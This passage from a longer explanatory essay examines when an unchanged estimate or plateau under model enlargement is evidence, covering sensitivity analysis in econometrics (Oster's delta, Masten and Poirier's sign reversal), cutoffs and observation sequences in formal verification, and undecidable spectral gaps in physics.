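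Huber and Kueck (2022), in *Testing the identification of causal effects in observational data*, show what an unchanged result can establish if the analyst rules out such cancellations. They also assume that *Y* affects none of the other variables, that *D* affects neither *S* nor the controls, and that *S* is associated with *D* given the controls. Under these assumptions, if *S* is independent of *Y* given *D* and the controls, then *S* has no connection with *Y* except through *D*, given the controls, and no hidden confounder links *D* and *Y*. The analyst doesn't have to assume in advance that *S* is an instrument.

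They applied the idea to American census data on whether having more children affects mothers' paid work. For *S*, they used whether the first two children were the same sex, since parents of two boys or two girls are more likely to have a third child. The results mostly pointed to a remaining association between *S* and work. Either their controls missed a confounder, or the children's sexes were related to work in some other way, or both, but the test could not distinguish between these possibilities.

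The test can completely miss bias from how cases entered the data. Suppose a dataset includes only factories that appeared in the news, and both inspections and accidents attract reporters. This selection biases the estimate, but Pearl shows that adding an instrument such as closeness leaves the estimate unchanged.

The formulas above also assume linear relationships. *Instrumental variables as bias amplifiers with general outcome and confounding* (2017) proves that amplification occurs in a much wider class of models, but finds exceptions. In Pearl's nonlinear examples, controlling for an instrument can reduce bias or create it where there was none.

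### Hundreds of regressions, few independent checks

Running more regressions helps only if they test different parts of the causal graph. *A Robustness Test for Estimating Total Effects with Covariate Adjustment* (Su and Henckel, 2022) gives an example in which the true effect is 1, but three sets of controls that a mistaken graph permits all give 1.25. A fourth set, which contains all seven available variables, gives 1, and the disagreement exposes the mistake. With a different mistaken graph, every permitted set gives 1.5, so comparing them cannot reveal the error.

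Su and Henckel also tested an accepted graph of how 11 molecules influence one another in human immune cells. For each of 36 pairs of molecules, they compared the estimates from every set of controls that the graph permitted, up to 419 sets per pair. The estimates conflicted for two pairs. But for 30 of the 36 pairs, they estimated that all the sets together provided only one independent check on the graph.

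They recommend choosing sets that together cover as many variables as possible but share few, and making some of the sets small. If a variable appears in every set, no regression shows what happens when it is left out. For an unmeasured confounder, Chen and Pearl's result suggests looking for a variable that strongly affects *D* and has no other connection with *Y*. In the factory example, one regression that includes closeness to the inspectors' office could reveal more than thousands that add variables unrelated to inspections.

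## Inferring the effect of unmeasured variables from measured ones

It can be hard to find a variable that, like closeness to the inspectors' office, strongly affects the supposed cause and has no other link with the outcome. Economists who lack one often assume instead that the variables they could not measure resemble the ones they did. If so, the change in an estimate when they add the measured variables indicates how much further it would move if they could add the rest.

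Papers that take reassurance from an estimate's stability when controls are added seldom state the assumption that unmeasured variables resemble measured ones. Oster (2019), in *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability*, examined 76 results from 27 articles in leading economics journals that had made this argument. Only one of the articles tried to apply the formal method then available, and it did so incorrectly. The standard regression model does not imply that measured and unmeasured variables are alike, so stability alone is not evidence that little bias remains.

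### Where the assumption comes from

*Selection on Observed and Unobserved Variables* (Altonji, Elder and Taber, 2005) developed that method to study whether Catholic high schools in the United States give students a better education than public ones. Catholic school students were more likely to graduate and go to college, but they also came from richer and better-educated families and had better grades before high school. The survey recorded many of these differences, but not everything about a family that affects both the choice of school and the child's later success.

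To make the groups more alike, Altonji and colleagues focused on students who had attended a Catholic school in eighth grade. After they added controls, attending a Catholic high school seemed to raise the probability of graduating by 0.08 and the probability of attending a four-year college by 0.15.

They then assumed *equal selection*. Roughly, this means that the part of the outcome explained by unmeasured variables has the same relationship with the choice of school as the part explained by measured ones. The assumption is reasonable if the measured variables are a random draw from all those that matter, and if there are so many variables that none dominates. These are strong conditions, but Altonji and colleagues consider their assumption no more objectionable than that of an ordinary regression, which requires the unmeasured part to have no relationship with the choice of school.

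Assuming equal selection lowered the estimated effect on graduation from 0.08 to 0.05, and on college attendance from 0.15 to 0.02 or 0.03. Altonji and colleagues treat these as lower bounds because they expect the unmeasured variables to be less closely related to the choice of school than the measured ones. For example, an illness in eleventh grade can affect graduation but not a choice the family made years earlier.

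They also calculated how strong selection on the unmeasured variables would have to be, relative to the measured ones, to account for the entire effect. It would have to be 3.55 times as strong for graduation, which they thought very unlikely, and 1.43 times as strong for college, which they thought unlikely. For math scores, even modest selection could explain the whole effect.

### Delta and the maximum R-squared

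Oster extended this method so that analysts can correct an estimate using figures from ordinary regressions, including *R²*, the share of the variation in the outcome that a regression explains. The analyst must also assume two numbers that do not come from the data.

The *maximum R²* is the R² the regression would have if it also included the unmeasured confounders. It may be well below 1, because some of the variation in the outcome may come from measurement error or chance.

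*Delta* (δ) compares how the two groups of variables are related to the supposed cause:

δ = (slope of the cause on the unmeasured index) / (slope of the cause on the measured index)

Each index combines a group of variables into one number, weighting each variable by its effect on the outcome. The slope is the coefficient from regressing the supposed cause on that index. If δ is 0, the unmeasured variables cause no bias. If δ is 1, the two slopes are equal, which is called equal selection. A negative δ means the measured and unmeasured variables are related to the cause in opposite directions.

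The working-paper version, Oster's *Unobservable Selection and Coefficient Stability* (2013), gives a simple approximation for values of δ close to 1:

corrected effect ≈ *b*₁ − δ × (*b*₀ − *b*₁) × (*R*ₘₐₓ − *R*₁) / (*R*₁ − *R*₀)

Here *b*₀ and *R*₀ are the estimate and *R²* without the controls, *b*₁ and *R*₁ are the estimate and *R²* with them, and *R*ₘₐₓ is the maximum *R²*. The last fraction is the variation still to be explained divided by the variation the controls explained.

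Suppose two studies estimate that one more inspection a year prevents 0.50 accidents per 1,000 workers, and adding controls lowers both estimates to 0.45. The maximum *R²* is 0.70 and δ is 1 in both studies, but the controls in the first explain much more of the variation in accidents.

| Study | *R²* without controls | *R²* with controls | Explained by controls | Left to explain | Corrected effect |
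|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong controls | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.40 |
| Weak controls | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.58 | 0.45 − 0.05 × 29 = −1.00 |

The same small change in the estimate is reassuring in the first study but alarming in the second, because the controls explained much less of the variation in the second. In the first study, the controls explained 0.30 of the variation and moved the estimate by 0.05, so explaining another 0.30 should move it by another 0.05. In the second, the controls explained only 0.02 and also moved the estimate by 0.05. The unmeasured variables have 29 times as much left to explain as the controls explained, so the correction is 29 times as large, and inspections now appear to cause accidents.

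Oster shows this with simulated data in which education has no effect on wages. Two components of ability affect wages, and one varies much more than the other. Without controls, the estimated effect of education is 0.202. Controlling for the component that varies more lowers the estimate to 0.002, while controlling for the other lowers it only to 0.200. The second estimate looks stable, but almost all of it is bias. The control raised *R²* by only about 0.01, so the formula multiplies the change of 0.002 by about 100, which brings the corrected effect to zero.

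### Choosing values for the two numbers

Oster suggests 1 as an upper limit for δ, for two reasons. Researchers usually try to collect the most important controls first, so the missing ones should matter less. Also, δ measures only the part of the missing variables that the controls cannot predict.

To test this limit, Oster built a dataset in which the true effect of education on wages was known, then hid some of its eight background variables, such as parents' education and number of siblings. Across 211 combinations of hidden variables, δ averaged 0.53 and fell between 0 and 1 in 83% of cases. In 32 cases it exceeded 1, and about 90% of those hid the education of at least one parent. A researcher would probably have included parents' education, so the limit may hold more often in practice. But the designers of the source survey had thought every hidden variable worth recording, so the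 test cannot show how δ behaves for variables nobody thought of.

Oster proposes setting the maximum *R²* to 1.3 times the value with controls. She bases this multiplier on randomized experiments, which should have little hidden confounding. At least 90% of the experimental results she examined would count as robust under it, compared with about 45% of the nonrandomized ones. The working paper had proposed 2.2.

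The 1.3 rule is lenient toward weak controls because its limit on what the unmeasured variables can explain shrinks as the controls explain less. For the study with weak controls, the maximum is 1.3 × 0.12 = 0.156, and the corrected effect is 0.36 instead of −1.00. For the study with strong controls, the corrected effect is 0.43. The two studies look similar again, but only because the assumed maximum changed.

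### A current case: ratings of language models

In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) used Oster's method to test whether people have become harder to please. They analyzed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They included only models whose versions were fixed. For the same pair of models, the share of votes in which people called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month between May 2023 and August 2024.

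The voters' standards may have risen, but they may also have asked harder questions. Chen and colleagues controlled for each prompt's language, length, and several measures of difficulty, and for whether the conversation had more than one turn. The trend fell only to 1.57 points a month, while *R²* rose from 0.001 to 0.020. They then calculated how large δ would have to be for unmeasured features of the prompts to explain the entire trend.

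| Assumed maximum *R²* | Monthly trend if δ is 1 | δ that brings the trend to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.026 (the 1.3 rule) | 1.53 | 35.9 |
| 0.040 | 1.42 | 10.8 |
| 0.050 | 1.35 | 7.1 |
| 0.100 | 0.98 | 2.7 |

Raising the maximum from 0.026 to 0.050 cuts the required δ from 35.9 to 7.1. Both maximums are low, and the votes do not show which is closer to the truth. The 1.3 rule gives such a large δ partly because the measured features explain only 2% of the variation, so the rule assumes the unmeasured ones explain at most another 0.6%.

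The trend is still fairly robust. Individual votes vary for many reasons besides the prompt, so even a complete description of the prompts would leave most of the variation unexplained. With δ at 1, the trend reaches zero only if the maximum share of variation explained is 0.23, about twelve times what the measured features explain. Chen and colleagues also have evidence that relies less on the resemblance assumption. The trend was 1.30 points a month on easy, single-turn English prompts, and 2.30 when they compared votes by the same person on the same pair of models more than a month apart.

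### Reversing the sign without passing through zero

Researchers usually report the δ that would make an effect exactly zero, as in the table above, and treat a large value as evidence of robustness. Masten and Poirier (2026) show in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that a much smaller δ can reverse the effect's sign.

Their main example is Satyanath, Voigtländer and Voth's 2017 study of 229 German towns and cities, which found that more people joined the Nazi Party in places with more clubs and associations per inhabitant. The estimated effect with controls is 0.17. If the maximum *R²* is 1, δ must reach −32 before the effect can be zero. But the effect can already be negative when δ is 0.586.

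The sign can change without the effect passing through zero because the exact relationship between δ and the effect is a cubic equation, with up to three solutions. As δ rises from 0, one solution increases from 0.17. When δ reaches 0.586, negative solutions also appear. All the solutions fit the data and the assumptions equally well.

| Assumed δ | Effects consistent with the data |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
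| 0.99 | −18.66, −0.087, 1.74 |
| 1 | −0.086, 1.89 |
| 1.01 | −0.084, 2.13, 15.64 |

The usual correction, which sets δ to exactly 1 and adds a further assumption, gives a single estimate of 0.53 for the effect. A researcher would conclude that hidden confounding had made the effect look too small. Masten and Poirier object that this correction is unreliable even when δ differs only slightly from 1, where the possible effects include −18.66 and 15.64.

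They prove that, if adding the controls changes the estimate at all and there is no limit on the size of the bias, the δ needed to change the sign is never more than 1. Researchers commonly require a value above 1 before they call a result robust, so by that standard the sign of an effect is never robust. This also applies to the chatbot study, whose large values of δ are those needed to make the trend exactly zero, rather than to change its sign.

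This is because δ can be close to 1 however large the bias is. Suppose the measured controls and one omitted variable account for almost all the variation in inspections. Let the number of inspections be *a* + *b*, where *a* is due to the controls, *b* is due to the omitted variable, and the two are uncorrelated.

The true effect of inspections could then be lower than the estimate by a large amount *B*, as long as the other variables make up the difference by adding about *B* × (*a* + *b*) to the outcome. The measured index is then roughly *Ba* and the unmeasured index is roughly *Bb*. Regressing inspections on either index gives a slope of about 1/*B*, so the ratio of the two slopes, δ, is about 1 whether *B* is 10 or 10,000. *B* can also be negative, so the bias can go in either direction.

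Few omitted variables are likely to determine the supposed cause so completely. Masten and Poirier therefore suggest that researchers state the largest bias they consider plausible and discard effects that imply a larger one. For the German towns, limiting the bias to twice the original estimate raises the δ needed to change the sign from 0.95 to 2.83 under the 1.3 rule. With a maximum *R²* of 1, it rises only from 0.586 to 0.676, because the first negative effects to appear are about as large in magnitude as the original estimate. Researchers can't solve this by continuing to tighten the limit, because once it is no larger than the estimate itself, they have assumed that the sign cannot change.

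The German study is not unusual. Masten and Poirier recalculated results from 58 published applications. In one group of 29 regressions that passed the usual test, the median δ needed to reduce the effect to zero was 2.46, but the median needed to change its sign was 1.21, even with the bias limited to ten times the estimate.

### What delta leaves out

Researchers often take a δ of 1 to mean that the measured and unmeasured variables are equally important. Masten and Poirier repeat an argument by Cinelli and Hazlett (2020) that this is wrong. If there is one variable of each kind, the two are uncorrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1, then:

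δ = (*p*₂ / *p*₁) / (*g*₂ / *g*₁)

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the effects of the measured and unmeasured variables on the supposed cause, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are their effects on the outcome. If both effects of the unmeasured variable are ten times as large as those of the measured one, δ is 10/10 = 1. If both are a tenth as large, δ is 0.1/0.1 = 1. Only the maximum *R²* distinguishes these cases, so an analyst who sets it by a rule of thumb leaves the most important judgment unexamined.

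The formulas also assume that the controls are uncorrelated with the missing variables, which is rarely plausible. Measured income, for example, is correlated with unmeasured wealth. Oster deals with this by counting only the part of the missing variables that the controls can't predict. But δ then depends on the unknown correlation between the measured and unmeasured variables, which makes it hard to judge what value is reasonable.

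Diegert, Masten and Poirier (2026), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters*, list eleven measures that compare measured with unmeasured variables, and they analyze six of them. They imagine a long list of relevant variables from which researchers measure some at random. They argue that a good measure should have two properties:

- *Consistency*: if researchers measure half the variables, the measure should approach 1 as the list grows longer.
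- *Monotonicity*: it should approach a value above 1 if they measure fewer than half, and a value below 1 if they measure more than half.

The original δ is consistent but not monotonic. If all the variables are uncorrelated, it approaches 1 whether a tenth or nine tenths of them are missing. Oster's version for correlated controls has neither property and can approach any number, even when researchers measure exactly half the variables. Diegert and colleagues also tried it on 22 variables from a study of the American frontier. It tended to be larger when most of the variables were measured than when most were missing, which is the reverse of what it should do.

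Cinelli and Hazlett's measure has both properties, at least under the conditions that Diegert and colleagues examined. So does their own earlier measure, which compares how much the unmeasured and measured variables make the supposed cause vary. When the variables are uncorrelated, it approaches 3 if nine tenths of them are unmeasured and 1/3 if one tenth are.

These measures make the resemblance assumption easier to state, but they cannot show that it is true. Diegert and colleagues use random selection only as a benchmark and do not think it describes how variables come to be measured in most real studies.

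### When a model contains only what people knew about

People who build a safety model include the variables they know about, perhaps from past accidents, textbooks or the instruments they already have, rather than choosing at random. Whether the missing variables matter less than the included ones depends on how the builders learned about the ones they included.

Oster's argument for a δ of at most 1 is most convincing when important variables are also easy to notice. If a factor raises the water in the tank by a meter every week, engineers will notice and look for the cause. They will probably find the largest everyday influences first, so the ones they have missed should be smaller.

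This reasoning fails for factors that have no effect until conditions are extreme. Suppose the upstream gate stayed shut throughout ten years of ordinary weather. A regression on water levels from those years might have an *R²* of 0.10 without controls and 0.99 with them. Even with a maximum *R²* of 1 and a δ of 1, the correction would be about 1% of the change that the controls produced. The remaining variables would seem almost irrelevant because the one that matters, the gate, had no effect while the engineers collected the data.

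The condition that no variable dominates is also a poor fit for safety, because analysts worry about a single omission that changes the verdict, as the gate did. Adversaries make the problem worse because they look for what the model leaves out, as in the Rowhammer attack on computer memory, and choose the omission that helps them most rather than a typical one.

A sequence of safety proofs also has no equivalent of *R²*, because *R²* is calculated from measurements of real outcomes. Engineers can see how much each addition to the model changes its prediction, but without those measurements they cannot tell how much of the real variation is still unexplained.

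The engineers could make the resemblance assumption more credible by, for example, choosing what to add at random from a list of causes that investigators identified in accidents at other tanks. Suppose they draw 20 causes, add each one to the model separately, and find that none raises the predicted peak by more than 0.4 m. If 14% of the causes on the list had larger effects, the chance of missing all of them in 20 draws would be about 0.86²⁰, or 5%, so the engineers could be fairly confident that fewer than 14% do. This is useful for estimating a typical effect, but to claim that no cause on the list would make the tank overflow, they would have to test every one. The list would also omit anything that has not yet caused an accident, which is a serious gap for a new kind of system.

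## When a plateau is a proof and when it is not

The tank engineers could not predict the effect of a fifth addition from four similar results. In formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs and protocols, an unchanged result can sometimes be enough to prove that the same result holds for every larger model. Enlargements in that field usually add more of what the model already contains, such as another copy of a process.

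### Protocols for any number of processes

A mutual exclusion protocol lets several processes (running programs) share a resource, such as a printer, and must never let two of them use it at once. A computer can check every state of a system with a few processes. But the designers want the protocol to be safe for every number of processes *n*, which means infinitely many systems.

Checking small systems does not prove that a protocol is safe at every size. Suppose the processes stand in a row, the first takes the number 1, each later one takes a number one higher than its left neighbor's, and a process with the number 50 ignores the rules. The protocol is safe with 2 to 49 processes and unsafe with 50 or more.

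Some classes of protocol have a proven *cutoff*, a size such that if all systems up to that size are safe, all larger ones are too. In 1995, Emerson and Namjoshi found fixed cutoffs for rings of processes that communicate only by passing a token. Cutoffs also exist for some protocols with richer communication, but they grow with the number of states each process can be in. Abdulla, Haziza and Holík found them too large to use on most of the examples in *All for the Price of Few*.

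Bhat and Nagar (2023), in *Automating Cutoff-based Verification of Distributed Protocols*, prove cutoffs by showing that any violation in a large system can be reproduced in a small one. One of their examples is a database that spreads its records over many computers, called nodes, and must never let two nodes own the same record. Suppose nodes A and B in a system of 1,000 nodes end up owning the same record. Bhat and Nagar construct a two-node system in which one node repeats A's relevant steps and the other repeats those of B and the remaining 998 nodes. The same violation occurs in this system, so if the two-node system has no violations, no larger system has one.

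Their program constructs this argument automatically, and a theorem prover checks it. The program proved cutoffs of one or two nodes for eight protocols, in under a tenth of a second for seven of them and about 30 seconds for the other. If the true cutoff is larger than the one it tries, the program produces no proof rather than a wrong one.

No algorithm can decide, for every protocol, whether it is safe for every *n*. Each process in a row of *n* can act as one cell of a computer's memory, so a protocol can run any program that fits in the row. Deciding whether such a protocol is safe for every *n* would mean deciding whether an arbitrary program ever reaches a given step, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that. *Parameterized Infinite-State Reactive Synthesis* (2025) describes verification for any number of processes as out of reach for all but the simplest models.

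Tools therefore restrict the protocols they accept or risk running forever. *Formal Verification of Parameterized Systems based on Induction* (Xiu, 2025) describes a method that starts from small instances and repairs a proof by induction using the cases where it fails. The method succeeded on 17 protocols.

### Finding a cutoff during the search

Kaiser, Kroening and Wahl's *Dynamic Cutoff Detection in Parameterized Concurrent Programs* (2010) looks for each program's cutoff while analyzing it, rather than using one formula for a whole class. As Abdulla and colleagues describe it, the method depends on searching backward from the unsafe states. It always reaches an answer, but only for a class of systems roughly equivalent to Petri nets, a standard model in which interchangeable tokens move between places. It can't handle processes arranged in a row or a tree.

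Abdulla and colleagues developed a method that finds a proof of safety for each protocol separately. They were inspired by strong evidence that systems with many similar processes often have a *small model property*, meaning that if an unsafe state is possible at all, it already appears with a few processes. This is a reason to take a plateau over small systems seriously, but it is only a tendency, and the row that fails at 50 is an exception.

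They demonstrate it on Burns' mutual exclusion protocol. The processes stand in a row, and each has a flag that the others can see. Each process follows these steps:

1. Lower the flag.
2. If any process to the left has its flag up, go back to step 1.
3. Raise the flag.
4. If any process to the left has its flag up, go back to step 1.
5. Wait until every process to the right has its flag down.
6. Use the resource, then go back to step 1.

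The protocol is unsafe if two processes can be at step 6 together. The method first records only which steps a single process can reach. A process can reach all six, and this record does not rule out two processes at step 6 together, so the first attempt is inconclusive.

The method then records which ordered pairs of steps two processes can occupy. Every process starts at step 1, so the only pair at first is (1, 1). In each round, the method builds every row of up to three processes that is consistent with the pairs found so far, tries every possible move, and records any new pairs. After about ten rounds, no new pairs appear. The record then contains all 36 possible pairs except (6, 5) and (6, 6). Since (6, 6) is missing, the protocol is safe for every *n*.

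Rows of three are enough because a move changes only one process. A process goes back to step 1 if at least one flag to its left is up, so that move can also happen in a row containing only the pair and one process with a raised flag. Other moves require certain flags to be down, so removing processes can't prevent them. Any new pair that could arise in a row of 2,000 therefore also arises in one of the short rows.

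The record may include pairs that no real system can reach, because a row can be consistent with the recorded pairs and still be impossible. The record is an *over-approximation*, a model that allows at least everything the real system can do. This can cause false alarms, as in the first attempt, but it can't cause a violation to be missed.

Abdulla and colleagues tried the method on 15 systems and proved 14 of them safe. Nine of the 14 needed records of only one or two processes at a time, one needed five and one needed six. The other three arrange their processes in a tree, and records of small trees of depth two were enough. The method failed on Kanban, a model of a production line, because it would have needed records of at least 20 processes and the computation was too large to finish. A researcher who had seen only the other 14 systems might have expected small records to be enough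 for Kanban too.

### Programs that take turns

The same question arises when the number of processes is fixed but they can interrupt each other any number of times. A program may run several *threads*, sequences of instructions that share memory. The computer switches between them unpredictably, and some bugs appear only after a particular series of switches. An uninterrupted run of one thread is called a context, or here a *turn*.

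Analysts can limit a multithreaded program to *k* turns among its threads, find everything it can do within that limit, and then raise *k* to enlarge the model. Experience suggests that most concurrency bugs appear within a few turns, so a program that passes for small *k* is probably safe. But if the threads can also call recursive procedures, no algorithm can always decide whether the program is safe for every *k*.

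Liu and Wahl (2018), in *CUBA*, studied when an unchanged result proves that no later change will occur. They call their approach *observation sequences*. For each *k*, the analyst records an observation, such as the set of states the program can reach within *k* turns. These sets never shrink, because any state reachable within three turns is also reachable within four.

In a constructed example, two threads share a counter that starts at 0. Thread A can change it from 0 to 1 or from 2 to 3, and thread B can change it from 1 to 2. The threads have no other memory.

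| Limit on turns | Values the counter can reach |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0, 1, 2 |
| 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| 4 | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

The last two sets are the same, which proves that the counter never goes above 3, however many turns the threads take. Any value reached on the fifth turn would have to follow from a value reachable within four turns. Those values are all reachable within three turns, so the value reached on the fifth turn would already be reachable within four. The same argument applies to every later turn.

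Liu and Wahl prove that, for any program of the kind they study, if the full set of reachable states stays the same once, it stays the same forever. The test's weakness is that the full set may never stop growing, because each time a procedure calls itself, the computer adds an entry to a *stack*, a list of unfinished calls that can grow without limit.

### A summary that pauses and grows again

To avoid this, an analyst can record only the shared memory and the top entry of each thread's stack, which Liu and Wahl call the *visible state*. A thread's next step depends on these, and most safety specifications concern nothing else. A program has finitely many visible states, so the set of reachable ones must eventually stop growing, but it can pause and grow again before then.

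Their example has two threads and a shared variable that starts at 0. Thread 1 can change the variable from 0 to 1, and later from 3 back to 0. Thread 2 has a stack with one entry, a 4. When the variable is 1, thread 2 can put a 6 underneath the 4 and set the variable to 3. When the variable is 0, thread 2 can remove the 4 from the top.

| Limit on turns | Full states reachable | Visible states reachable |
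|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 11 | 7 |
| 5 | 14 | 8 |
| 6 | 17 | 8 |

Within the first two turns, thread 2 can put a 6 under the 4. On the third turn, thread 1 can set the variable back to 0. The program then looks as it did at the start, with the variable at 0 and a 4 on top of the stack, so the number of visible states stays at six. But the stack now contains a hidden 6, and on the fourth turn thread 2 can remove the 4 and expose the 6.

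Suppose the specification forbids a 6 on top of the stack. An analyst who stopped when the visible states first repeated would have declared an unsafe program safe. The number of full states rose from six to eight during that pause, so it gave no such false signal. But in this example that number grows forever, because thread 2 can keep adding 6s.

Any observation sequence for these programs will, for some program, either grow forever or pause before it has finished growing. Otherwise, an analyst could decide whether any of these programs is safe by waiting for the first repeat, and no method can decide that for all of them.

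Liu and Wahl's solution is to run a further test at each new pause. The test uses the fact that the first new visible state after a pause must come from a thread removing an entry from its stack and exposing what was beneath it. If a thread instead adds an entry or changes the top one, the result depends only on what was already visible, so it would have appeared before the pause ended.

The analyst lists the visible states that removing a stack entry might produce. Calculating exactly which ones are reachable would be as hard as the original problem, so the analyst uses an over-approximation that tracks only the top entry of each stack. When a thread removes that entry, the simplified model allows the stack to be empty or to have as its new top any entry that the program ever places beneath another. If the program has already reached every state on the list, the plateau is permanent.

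In the example, the list contains two states, one with an empty stack and one with a 6 on top. At the first pause the program has reached only the state with the empty stack, so the analyst must continue. By the second pause it has reached both, which proves that no visible states beyond the eight already found can appear. If the simplified model puts a state on the list that the real program can't reach, the test never succeeds and the search may run forever.

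### How the test performed

*Interprocedural Context-Unbounded Program Analysis Using Observation Sequences* (Liu, Wahl and Reps, 2020) tests the method on 14 programs of 36 to 362 lines. Some were tested with several different numbers of threads, making 24 cases in all. The table gives some of the results.

| Program | Threads | Result | Turns until visible states settle | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
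| Bluetooth driver, version 1 | 2 | Bug within 4 turns | 6 | 0.26 s |
| Bluetooth driver, version 3 | 2 | Safe | 6 | 0.47 s |
| Search tree | 4 | Safe | 4 | 45 s |
| File crawler | 3 | Safe | 6 | 0.03 s |
| SlicTalk | 2 | Safe | 5 | 43 min |
| Stefan-1 | 8 | Out of memory | Unknown | Unknown |

The method proved 16 cases safe, found bugs in seven and ran out of memory on one. In the 23 cases it finished, the visible states settled within two to seven turns. All the bugs appeared within three or four turns, which supports the belief that most bugs appear early. An older tool that checks only a fixed number of turns also found no bug in version 3 of the Bluetooth driver, but could not prove there was none.

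The researchers translated C or Java code into simplified programs whose variables are all either true or false, and these proofs are exact for the simplified programs. Increasing the number of turns can't reveal a mistake in the translation or a hardware fault that the simplified program doesn't include.

### Lattices that change without warning

Physicists face a similar problem when they study materials. They often model a material as a lattice, a grid of sites that interact with their neighbors. To predict how an enormous lattice behaves, they calculate the properties of a series of small ones and extrapolate. This has worked well in many cases, but *Size-Driven Quantum Phase Transitions* (Bausch, Cubitt and colleagues, 2015) presents models for which extrapolation gives completely wrong answers.

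Each model has the same interactions between neighbors at every lattice size. Up to a threshold size, its lowest-energy state is classical, meaning that every site has a definite state of its own. Above the threshold, the lowest-energy state is the toric code, a highly quantum state in which sites across the lattice are entangled. The threshold depends on how many basic states each site can have.

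| States per site | Largest lattice that looks classical |
|---|---|
| 4 | 2 × 2 |
| 6 | 15 × 15 |
| 7 | 84 × 84 |
| 8 | 420 × 420 |
| 9 | About 33 million on each side |
| 10 | About 5.2 × 10³⁶⁵³⁴ on each side |

A physicist studying the model with seven states per site could get the same answer for every lattice up to 84 × 84 and still be wrong about all larger ones. The energy needed to disturb the lowest-energy state also stays constant up to that size, so the physicist would see no gradual decline in it before the change.

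In these models, simple rules produce a pattern that repeats only over long distances. Two of each site's states belong to the toric code, and the others act as colors. Neighboring colors must fit together, like tiles with matching edges. In the model with seven states, different rows of the pattern repeat every 4, 3 and 7 tiles, so the whole pattern repeats every 84 tiles, the smallest number that 4, 3 and 7 all divide. One arrangement of colors appears once in each full repeat, and the rules give it a high energy. Smaller lattices need not contain this arrangement. In larger ones, it raises the colored pattern's energy above that of the toric code, which then becomes the lowest-energy state.

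For nine and ten states, the colors instead encode the steps of a small computer program that runs for a very long time before halting, and the high energy applies only once the program halts. With this method, the threshold grows faster than any computable function as the number of states per site increases.

### Why no general rule for extrapolation exists

*Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* (Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf, 2015) proves a stronger result about the *spectral gap*, the difference between a material's lowest energy and its next-lowest. A model is *gapped* if it has a single lowest-energy state and the gap stays above some fixed positive value as the lattice grows without limit. It is *gapless* if the energies above the lowest form a continuous range in an infinite lattice.

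"Undecidability of the Spectral Gap" constructs models whose interactions encode a computer program. A model has a spectral gap of at least 1 if its program halts and is gapless if the program runs forever. A method that could classify every such model as gapped or gapless would therefore decide whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

Cubitt and colleagues conclude that any method of extrapolating from finite lattice sizes must fail in general. This rules out a general formula for cutoffs, which would take a model's interactions and return a lattice size beyond which the answer never changes. With such a formula, a physicist could check the lattices up to that size and know the answer for the infinite one. Each of these models whose program halts has a size at which the gap appears, but no algorithm can calculate that size for all of them.

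Researchers designed all these models to behave this way. Bausch and colleagues think the systems physicists usually simulate are unlikely to contain such surprises, and Cubitt and colleagues call their own models highly artificial. The results therefore give little reason to distrust a particular extrapolation about an ordinary material, but they show that justifying it requires knowledge of that material.

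Sometimes that knowledge gives a cutoff. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (2026) starts with a family of one-dimensional chains whose gap is undecidable and adds a small disturbance to the interactions. The disturbed family has a critical size. The infinite chain is gapped if the lowest energy is at least 1 for every chain up to that size, and gapless if the lowest energy is below 0 for any of them.

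The undecidability proofs also depend on how the models treat the edges of the lattice. *The bulk spectral gap is certifiable from above but uncomputable from below* (2026) considers the interior of an infinite system, where edges have no effect. Finite calculations can then prove upper limits on the gap, but no algorithm can provide equally tight lower limits for every model. Program analysis has a similar asymmetry, since a long enough search will find any bug but may never prove that there is none.

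### What makes a repeat final

In the successful proofs, a known rule produces each result from the one before. If *x*ₖ is the result after *k* enlargements and *f* is the rule, then

*x*ₖ₊₁ = *f*(*x*ₖ)

If *x*ₖ₊₁ equals *x*ₖ, every further application of *f* gives the same result. For the shared counter, *x*ₖ is the set of values reachable within *k* turns, and *f* adds every value the threads can reach with one more turn.

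A constructed example shows what the rule requires. Identical water tanks stand in a row down a valley, and each drains into the next through a pipe that carries at most 5 cubic meters a second. Each tank also collects 2 cubic meters of rain a second, and any water the pipe can't carry goes into a side channel. The figures below are in cubic meters per second.

| Tank | Water arriving | Into the next tank | Into the side channel |
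|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| 5 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The flow into the next tank follows the rule *f*(*x*) = the smaller of *x* + 2 and 5. Tanks 3 and 4 both pass on 5, so every later tank receives the same 7 as tank 4. If each side channel can carry 3, no tank will overflow, however long the row is.

A plateau is a proof only if the repeated result includes everything the rule uses. Suppose each side channel can carry only 1.5. Tanks 1 to 3 are safe, but tank 4 overflows. An engineer who recorded only "safe" or "overflows" would see three identical results before the failure, because those labels omit the flow that determines what happens next. The visible states in Liu and Wahl's example likewise omit the hidden 6. In the lattice models, the same interactions apply at every size, but the gap of one lattice does not determine the gap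 of the next.

Adding newly thought-of variables to a world model follows no such rule. In the original tank example, the model with the slow sensor did not determine that an upstream gate would come next, or what the gate would do. The same is true when climate modelers add nitrogen or an ocean, and when risk analysts use stopping rules to decide when to leave out further accident scenarios.

The engineers might still be able to use Liu and Wahl's further test. They would ask how anything missing from their model could raise the water above the highest level predicted so far. It would have to bring in more water, let less out, or reduce the space in the tank. If they could prove limits on all three that hold whatever the cause, such as the most water the whole valley can deliver, they would not need to think of the gate. The proof would depend on those limits, which the engineers would have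 to establish by measuring the valley and the tank.

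## Omissions that are small one by one and large together

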